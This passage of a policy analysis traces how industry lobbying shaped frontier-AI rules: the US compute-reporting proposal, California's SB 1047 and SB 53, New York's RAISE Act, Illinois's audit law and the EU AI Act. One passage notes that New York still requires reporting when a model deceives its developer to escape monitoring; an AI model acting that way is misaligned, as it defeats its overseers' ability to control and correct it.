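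The complaint about hours is harder to assess. The Chamber treated 333 hours as BIS's maximum for each company, but it is the lowest average that fits BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours in total. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours. BIS gave no estimate in dollars, but if an hour of expert time costs $200, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year. If BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, the industry would pay $10 million, or about $670,000 for each of 15 companies. That is less than half a percent of the $140 million it might cost to train one model at the threshold. The Center for AI Policy also thought compliance costs were minimal compared with the cost of large training runs.

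Money may be the wrong measure. The Chamber pointed out that each report would need people from infrastructure, modeling, red-teaming, business forecasting and legal teams, and some of those people are scarce. SIIA's concern about start-ups is less persuasive, since a start-up that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can presumably pay someone to report it.

How often companies report has a larger effect on what the government can learn. Suppose a company files its notice on April 15 and decides the next day to train a model on a cluster at the threshold. At 40 percent utilization, the run ends in mid-May, two months before the next quarterly notice. Under an annual schedule, the run could go unreported for eleven months after it ended. Annual notices with a six-month planning window would also leave half of each year uncovered, so BIS would have had to lengthen the window. The trade associations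 presented their request as a way to save effort, but granting it in full would have made the notices more a record of past training than an early warning.

MIRI noted that quarterly notices had a weaker version of this problem. It suggested that companies report unplanned runs within about a business week, partly to remove any reason to start risky runs just after filing. MIRI also wrote that reports less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. That overlaps somewhat with the positions of CCIA and SIIA, which would both have accepted reports twice a year. A six-month schedule with prompt notice of unplanned runs might have given each side most of what it said it wanted.

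The Center for Data Innovation's proposal to use a performance threshold would have changed the rule the most. The think tank made the common objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, and MIRI partly agreed. But a performance threshold can't trigger notice of a planned training run, because there is no model to test yet. Using performance alone would therefore have given up much of the advance notice, whether or not the think tank intended that. BIS could have kept compute as the trigger for advance notice and used performance to bring additional models under the rule.

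It also argued that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on model weights. That is true of many small projects, but some organization has to pay for a $140 million training run, and BIS could have asked that organization to report.

SIIA's requests about the questionnaire deserve attention, though people reading only for thresholds are likely to overlook them. SIIA said that outside evaluators are "not typically in a position to make general determinations" about whether a model is suitable for deployment. It also preferred that companies be asked whether they had the right safeguards rather than about pausing. The government still has good reason to ask companies directly whether they would ever stop a dangerous project, even if both points accurately described company practice in 2024.

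The safety groups' requests were at least as ambitious. Chaudhry wanted every red-team report to include raw data, because an average can hide the most dangerous result. In his example, 100 biologists test whether a model helps them obtain a biological weapon. They find an average improvement of 10 percent, but ten of them find 20 percent. He also proposed a registry of large collections of chips and, over time, chips that could verify their own location. He acknowledged that some of his proposals might go beyond the authority the order gave BIS.

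Chaudhry suggested that a threshold of 10^19 operations per second might suit clusters better than 10^20. A cluster running at 10^19 would need 10^7 seconds at full use to perform 10^26 operations. That is about 116 days, or roughly one reporting quarter. MIRI said that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which weakens a fixed threshold over time. At that rate, a result that initially took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, far below the reporting threshold.

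### What the missing final rule means

No final rule appeared. A Federal Register tracker still listed the notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) as a proposed rule in February 2026, long after Trump had revoked the order it was meant to carry out. The comments therefore cannot have changed a final text, and they do not prove that industry weakened compute reporting.

The letters are also poor evidence that the comments stopped the rule. The trade associations asked for fewer reports, but the outcome was no reports, which none of them had requested in writing. The change of president came just over three months after the comment deadline. That is a short time in which to finish a rule of this kind, so the rule could have failed to appear even without lobbying.

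The letters may also understate how much companies disliked the rule. They were public and addressed to an administration that clearly intended to go ahead. An association had good reason to ask for a lighter rule even if its members preferred none, because it might lose any say over the details if it opposed the rule outright. The comments are best read as what companies were willing to request openly from that administration, which may differ from what they wanted from the next one.

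### Whether comments change rules

Researchers disagree about how much businesses gain from commenting on rules that agencies finished. Early studies found little evidence that commenting gave businesses disproportionate influence, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. However, *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, analyzed about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with the business share of the comments.

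Businesses sent more than 57 percent of those comments and public interest groups only 6 percent, according to the Center for American Progress. Six percent is about 100 comments, a small sample for detecting an effect. The balance was quite different among the letters on the BIS proposal, where MIRI's letter was eleven pages long and CCIA's and SIIA's were four pages each. At least in the public file, this is the reverse of Wagner's worry that industry buries agencies in material.

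Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests that an agency's citation of a comment doesn't by itself show that the comment influenced the rule. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarize the results, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

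A company that appears many times in a final rule may therefore have lost most of its arguments. This complicates findings such as those in *Comments that Count*, which found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was more likely to cite public companies' letters on its corporate governance rules. But the study also links those letters to material changes, which is much better evidence. Love's result and the Yackees' are compatible, since businesses can lose on most of their requests and still succeed more often than anyone else.

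*DOCKET* (2026) examines how often agencies adopt commenters' wording. It used a language model to classify 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision in both a proposed and a final rule. The agency adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8 percent of cases, addressed the concern in its own words in 15.8 percent, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4 percent. In the rest, the comment and the provision shared a topic but showed no sign of influence. Agencies borrowed phrasing more often when they added a provision (26 percent of cases) than when they modified one (10.8 percent). A person who checked a sample by hand confirmed 80 percent of the labels for borrowed phrasing. These figures apply only to comments that already matched a provision, so the success rate for comments in general could be quite different.

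Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that requests to clarify language led to changes more than half the time, while requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies gave detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal foundation but rarely changed policy because of them. If BIS had behaved like the agencies he studied, the question about clusters that companies had already reported would have had a good chance of getting a helpful answer. The request for annual reports would have been less likely to succeed, although BIS had invited alternatives to its schedule. My best guess is that the rule would have become clearer, perhaps with a somewhat lighter schedule.

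Comments also arrive late in the life of a rule. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker used a language model to code more than 65,000 comment letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies agreed with the proposal 64 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for individual investors. After the researchers controlled for the question at issue, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with the proposal, but only 1.2 points more likely to agree with provisions that the SEC adopted. Companies that met with SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to see their views in a proposal. The researchers measured agreement rather than causation, and they say their results do not prove regulatory capture.

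Studies of comments can miss this earlier stage because companies meet extensively with regulators while a rule is still in development, and those meetings leave few texts to analyze (Libgober 2023). Companies can also lobby the White House budget office, which reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying during it was associated with changes to the rules. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but they found no such pattern when only public interest groups did. BIS classed its proposal as a significant regulatory action, so anyone who wanted to influence it could lobby the budget office as well.

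BIS changed one important detail, the definition of a large cluster, before the public could comment. The order's definition, which Chaudhry quotes, required links above 100 gigabits per second and machines in a single data center. The proposal raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters, and dropped the single-data-center condition, which would include others. A pure concession to industry would probably only have narrowed the definition, so this looks more like a technical revision. But BIS had surveyed the leading developers between the order and the proposal, and the public comments cannot show whether any of them suggested the change.

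## Successive drafts compared: California, New York and Illinois

The federal reporting rule was never finalized, but three state laws were, and their drafts show which provisions were removed and roughly when. Drafts are better evidence of influence than a comment letter because they show that the text changed. But they rarely record who asked for a change, and a governor may remove the same provision out of concern about a lawsuit or about donors. Checking whether the reasons officials gave fit what they did next helps separate these explanations.

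### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated developers' conduct as well as their disclosures. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to the text at ETO AGORA, before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to halt the training and shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

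SB 1047 also came close to compute reporting. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to cut off any resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*. The bill defined a cluster with the same figures as Biden's order. SB 53 has no comparable requirements. California therefore uses compute to decide which developers to regulate, but does not require anyone to report a training run or a cluster to the state.

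Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. The same committee's analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as narrower than its predecessor and "light-touch".

| | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025, with committee amendments | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
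| Liability | For harm or imminent threats, as well as breaches of the rules | Civil penalties for breaches | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must explain its reasoning | Allowed |
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | Annual, from 2030 | None |
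| Large computing clusters | Customer checks and power to cut off training | No duty | No duty |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |

California's bill lost these provisions in two stages. Wiener had dropped the direct controls on models by the summer of 2025, but the audits and the wider duty to report stolen weights stayed in the bill until the last weeks before passage.

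### The veto and the expert report

The veto explains the first stage, but Newsom's stated reason for it fits poorly with what he signed a year later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to a threshold based on computation and cost. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

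SB 53 has both of the faults Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so it applies even less to small developers than SB 1047 did, and its duties don't depend on where a model is used. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that the threshold was not his decisive objection to SB 1047. The biggest difference between the two bills is how much they required of the companies they covered.

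Newsom gave two other reasons that fit better. He wrote that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is an objection to the bill's duties. He also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, and after the veto he convened the group of experts that reported in June 2025. Their report defended compute thresholds as imperfect but necessary, so he may have changed his mind about them. Or he may have disliked the duties from the start and chosen the objection that was easiest to defend in public.

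Newsom opens the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor would have reason to worry about that industry without being lobbied, but lobbyists also raised the concern with him. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, describes "fierce industry opposition" to SB 1047. Not all developers were equally opposed. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a less prescriptive bill and then told Newsom that the amended version was probably worth having, so the veto went further than at least one leading developer wanted.

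Amendments both weakened and strengthened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. An Assembly committee proposed outside audits starting in 2028, and the later text moved the start up to 2026.

The expert report had a large effect on SB 53. The committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and several of the July amendments were also based on the report. For example, the committee added an audit requirement because the experts had recommended third-party assessment. The report can therefore explain why SB 53 relied on transparency, but not why the legislature later removed the audit requirement.

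### The last weeks of SB 53

Between July and September the legislature raised the revenue threshold, removed the audits and narrowed the duty to report stolen weights. The July version required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use on their websites. Under the signed law, developers send these assessments to a state office instead, and the public has no right to see them. The legislature also removed a provision that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation.

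At least one change made the law stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The signed law lowered the casualty figure to 50.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in July. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations took the position "opposed unless amended", in effect offering to drop their opposition in return for changes. Wiener's supporters included the youth group Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which both sponsored the bill.

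The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the revenue threshold, because a later Assembly analysis lists the increase among changes meant to address opponents' concerns. For the provisions on audits and stolen weights, the only evidence is timing. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for his correspondence with industry representatives and got no response. Legislative officials declined to release it, citing an exemption for legislators in California's open records law. The same outlet found that Anthropic, which it calls the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. Anthropic's disclosures don't show what it asked for.

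Legislators may have had innocent reasons for dropping the audits. The committee called AI auditing a "nascent industry" and delayed the requirement until 2030 for that reason, so legislators may have seen little point in a duty more than four years away. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill. Neither reason explains the change on stolen weights as well, because reporting a theft takes a company very little effort and state officials would presumably want to know about it before anyone is hurt.

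### New York: three versions of one law

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. New York governors can also negotiate changes to a bill in private, known as chapter amendments, and sign the bill on condition that the legislature later passes them.

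In December Hochul sent the legislature a draft that crossed out the entire bill and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The first and last columns below follow the official texts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and *S. 8828*. Hochul's office did not publish the December draft, so the middle column relies on press reports. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) describes a leaked copy, while Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, and Lapowsky, writing in the AI news outlet Transformer, spoke to people who had read the draft.

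| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue; lighter duties for the rest |
| Models made by distillation | Covered if compute cost exceeds $5 million | Provision removed | Provision removed |
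| Releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, unless there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the state homeland security division | Press accounts mention none | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
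| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | Press accounts give none | January 1, 2027 |

The sponsors' clearest success was keeping the 72-hour deadline, but the amended law also changed which incidents a company must report. Under the June bill, a developer had 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, the theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The June bill also covered the failure of an important safety control, which is no longer reportable by itself.

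San Francisco Public Press sees this as a change from prevention to documenting disasters. That slightly overstates the change, because developers must still report one important kind of near miss, in which a model deceives the developer outside a test to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even so, under the June bill, the state would have learned of many more incidents before they did any damage. A short reporting deadline is much less useful when the reporting period usually starts after someone is hurt.

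The change in coverage matters most for companies that spend heavily before earning much. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has no revenue but is thought to be training large models. The June bill would have imposed its full duties on such a company. Its distillation clause was aimed at developers like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul's draft "let China off the hook".

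Some amendments, however, tightened the rules. As in California, the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50. Large developers must now send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and must disclose their main owners.

The amended law's compute threshold is also more durable. The June bill covered a model only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. At 2024 prices, a run just above the threshold might have cost about $140 million. If cloud prices fell by a third, the same run would cost about $93 million, and the amended law would still cover it but the June bill would not have. But the amended law's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that ignored its own lighter duties under the law would not face those fines.

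Some of the losses predate Hochul's rewrite. Bores's bill originally required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that an earlier amendment removed both. The text that passed in June confirms this. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, from the law firm Cooley, nonetheless lists both among the December changes, which makes the governor's rewrite look more drastic than it was. Bores's office said that existing labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did.

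### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December, before he introduced the bill. Some sent detailed comments, but others did not. He said certain California venture capital groups that had declined to suggest edits later became some of the biggest spenders against the bill.

Transformer traced much of the spending to the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", including paid recruitment of people to "champion responsible AI". The group also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, and its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million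 times. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called for a veto of the act. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* argued that the bill would impose "crushing costs on startups" and leave the market to the largest companies. The group, which was backed by investors and wanted less regulation, was arguing that regulation protects incumbents. The revenue test in Hochul's draft exempted start-ups from the main duties, which addressed the complaint whether or not that was why she included the test.

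Dayen reports that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York technology companies, held fundraisers for Hochul's reelection campaign. Supporters of the bill also held fundraisers for her, and Bores helped raise nearly $250,000 at one event. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill the bill or water it down. Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendments. His account is useful evidence of the pressure on him, which he experienced directly, but weaker evidence of Hochul's reasons. He did confirm that her office insisted on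 California's approach and would not be persuaded otherwise. One person who had read Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that a super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections) had "scared her" by attacking Bores in his race for Congress, and described this as a gut reaction.

Industry pressure went against most of the opinion legislators heard. Of the 79 letters they received about the bill, 73 supported it, and a poll found 84 percent of New Yorkers in favor.

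### Did the industry write Hochul's draft?

Hochul's draft closely matched a public request from Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, who told reporters that New York should align its rules with California's to create a national standard. San Francisco Public Press later estimated that the parts of the draft taken from California's SB 53 were about 95 percent the same as the original.

But Lapowsky's sources said that the draft went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought. In negotiations with lawmakers, the group had reportedly preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. This account is fairly credible, because the sources were critical of the draft and had no obvious reason to make a trade group look moderate. It suggests that Hochul's office was copying California rather than working from Tech:NYC's requests. Two other groups, NetChoice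 and the American Innovators Network, wanted no law at all, and the draft was a compromise compared with that.

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the final law is less informative. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both companies welcomed having similar laws in two large states. They already had to comply with SB 53, so a New York law that mostly repeated it would add little to their obligations. Their support suggests that leading developers don't oppose every rule, but they would also have supported the law if they had got the version they wanted. Nor does it show what they said privately about the June bill.

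Hochul's explanation fits some of her changes to the bill. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The June bill relied heavily on the word "reasonable", and its ban on releasing models depended on what counted as an "unreasonable risk", which a governor could sincerely worry about. The amended law is also more specific about safety plans, which must now cover ten listed topics. But a lack of specificity is no reason to cut the fines by 90 percent or to allow 15 days for reporting an incident. Those changes make sense only as a way to match California or to ease the burden on companies.

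Matching California is a legitimate reason in itself, because developers operate nationally and small differences between two sets of rules create legal work without making anyone safer. The administration was also threatening to challenge state AI laws, which made a shared approach more attractive. Hochul's abrupt method isn't evidence of industry influence either. New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) describes how her office twice proposed sweeping late amendments to the Grieving Families Act, a bill unrelated to AI, then refused to negotiate further and vetoed it.

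Alignment with California's law doesn't rule out industry influence, because Hochul was copying a text that companies had already helped to soften. Influence over one law can spread to another this way without further lobbying. One oddly specific example is the rule that a theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt. It first appeared in California shortly before SB 53 passed, and then in New York's amendments, although Gounardes's office says the sponsors had deliberately written their version to close that loophole. If a company asked for the rule, it probably did so in Sacramento, where the relevant correspondence is closed to the public.

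Industry pressure probably made Hochul more willing to reopen the bill, and it may have determined how far she went at first. She might well have asked for something close to SB 53 anyway. The industry also does not seem to have got everything it wanted in the final negotiations, since the sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, tripled the fine for repeat violations and gained a regulator that can write rules. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) quotes Bores as saying they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

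### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois acted next and went further by requiring annual independent audits, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It uses the same thresholds as the California and New York laws and takes its 72-hour deadline and fines from New York's.

From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it is following its own safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must report any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and five years afterward. (How independent such an auditor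 can be depends partly on who chooses and pays it, a question for the later discussion of overseeing bodies.)

SB 315 also protects whistleblowers, which New York's law does not. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to any employee who raises a concern. All three states let developers satisfy certain state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. That condition would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode the state law entirely.

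OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill in the legislature, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The main objection to the audits came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, whose representative told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. This argument, which is close to the one for delaying audits in California, failed in Illinois.

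SB 1047 was the strictest of the four bills and SB 53 was much lighter, but New York's law ended up somewhat stricter than SB 53, and Illinois's is stricter than New York's. Two of the leading developers also backed an audit requirement that California's legislature had removed less than a year before. Companies steadily weakening each new law cannot explain this pattern. Perhaps the two developers never minded audits much, and the resistance in California came from trade associations and smaller companies. They may also have changed their minds as outside evaluation became more common, as one would hope of a company that had sincerely called the science too young.

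They also gave up little by supporting the bill. The audits start eighteen months after the signing and apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that aligned state laws could set a "de facto national direction". A company that expects a federal law to replace the state laws has less to lose by supporting them in the meantime.

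The Illinois audits are also narrower than those in SB 1047. They check whether a company has done what it promised, while SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether a developer complied with state rules, including the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework perfectly and still release something dangerous.

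Lawmakers have restored some of the checks on what companies report, but not the limits on what they may do. None of the three state laws prohibits a developer from releasing a model that is too dangerous, or requires it to be able to shut a model down. This would be consistent with industry influence if the largest developers accept disclosure and some outside checking as long as they keep the final decision about release. It would also be consistent with legislators doubting their own ability to judge when a model is safe. The drafts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. One of the smallest and least defensible changes has also lasted. Illinois copied the clause on stolen weights, so a developer whose frontier model was stolen would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states unless it led to death or injury.

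## Meeting records and leaked papers: the European Union's AI Act

California has not released the correspondence that might show who asked for the late changes to SB 53. More evidence of this kind exists in the European Union, where officials log many of their meetings with lobbyists. Campaigners and journalists have also obtained papers that companies sent privately to European governments, so researchers can compare what companies requested with the final text of the EU's AI Act.

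### Duties and the 10^25 threshold

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, developers of these models ("providers" in the Act) must publish a detailed summary of their training content and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it.

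Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these providers must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold (EY, 2025). It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months.

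The duty to notify is a form of compute reporting. A provider has two weeks to give notice after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The second condition can make the notice due earlier. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations on a cluster that can perform 10^20 per second, at 40 percent utilization. The run takes about 14.5 days and passes the 10^25 threshold on the third day. If the two weeks started only then, the notice could arrive after training had ended. The two weeks start earlier because the company knew the total when it planned the run.

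Although the European duty is narrower than what BIS proposed in the United States, it is binding law. It requires one notice per model, with no quarterly updates and nothing about clusters, and a provider may argue in its notice that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The European Commission proposes EU laws, Parliament and the Council each adopt a position, and all three then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by its use and had no separate rules for models with many uses.

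In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper that TIME magazine published in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. On this view, the heavy duties belong to the company that uses the model to build a hiring tool, for example. Microsoft made the same argument to the Commission in March 2023, asking for regulation focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

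That same month, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading work on the bill proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had dropped the idea and written separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to show the authorities how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. OpenAI got the classification it wanted but faced new duties it had not requested.

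The paper predates the change by nine months, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the change, because other companies wanted the same thing and the argument had some merit. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, said that the high-risk label "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

The paper does not prove that OpenAI's public calls for regulation were insincere. Sam Altman's licensing proposal covered only the most capable models, while the high-risk label that the paper opposed could have covered GPT-3 and weaker systems. The two positions are compatible, although together they would have spared OpenAI's existing models from most binding rules until a licensing agency existed. Altman also said in 2023 that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat.

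### What the meeting counts can show

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its figures should be treated with some caution, but it does explain how it produced them. For Parliament, it used records that the website Parltrack had collected on October 12, 2023. MEPs had registered 12,924 meetings with lobbyists that year. The group counted a meeting as AI-related if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, which gave 277 meetings. It then sorted the lobbyists using public information.

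Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings, or 67 percent, up from 56 percent in 2019–2022. Civil society groups had about one in ten. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics.

These counts leave out unregistered meetings and those with vague titles like "digital policy". They cover all of AI policy, not just general-purpose models. They also put Google in the same category as companies that buy models, which might prefer the duties to fall on Google. But only very large errors of this kind would change the overall result. If the group had missed 50 Commission meetings with civil society, industry would still have had 57 percent of the total.

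The counts are much weaker evidence of influence. March 2023 was the busiest month in Parliament, with 67 meetings, but MEPs also proposed the new obligations that month, so lobbyists were probably responding to the proposal. Parliament held 225 of the year's 277 meetings before its June vote, and it still adopted duties that the largest companies thought too heavy.

The public also cannot use freedom of information requests to get MEPs' meeting notes, so it is hard to find out what anyone said. Kim van Sparrentak, an MEP from the Dutch Greens, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her that it was doing all it could on safety and asked for "flexibility". She said Microsoft's ethics staff wanted voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones.

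### France, Germany and Italy

The trilogue papers are more informative than the counts. The group obtained many of them from the Swedish government, which had received them as a member state. In September 2023 Google wrote that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not yet on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the three institutions' drafts.

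Microsoft also seems to have had inside information. A paper dated October 13 argued for covering only the most capable category of models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering separate tiers.

The most serious challenge came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, in a joint paper reported by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three countries' opposition to binding rules.

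France and Germany each had a company to protect. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral, wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organize an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the rules, and sat on a French government committee on AI with one of Mistral's founders.

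In a press release at the time, Corporate Europe Observatory said the governments were under pressure from "Big Tech and their own industry". The evidence is much stronger for pressure from their own industry than from Big Tech. O had unusually good access, and his argument closely matched his government's position. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had invested in it, but neither fact shows that an American company directed its lobbying. The French government also had its own reasons to want a national AI industry, and might have taken the same position if O had never joined Mistral.

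Negotiators agreed on binding duties that December, after a 36-hour session, instead of the self-regulation the three governments had sought. Mistral and Aleph Alpha still benefited from the compromise. Parliament's draft would have put its main duties on every foundation model, but the final Act reserves the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk, which were probably all American at the time.

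### Who shaped the Code of Practice

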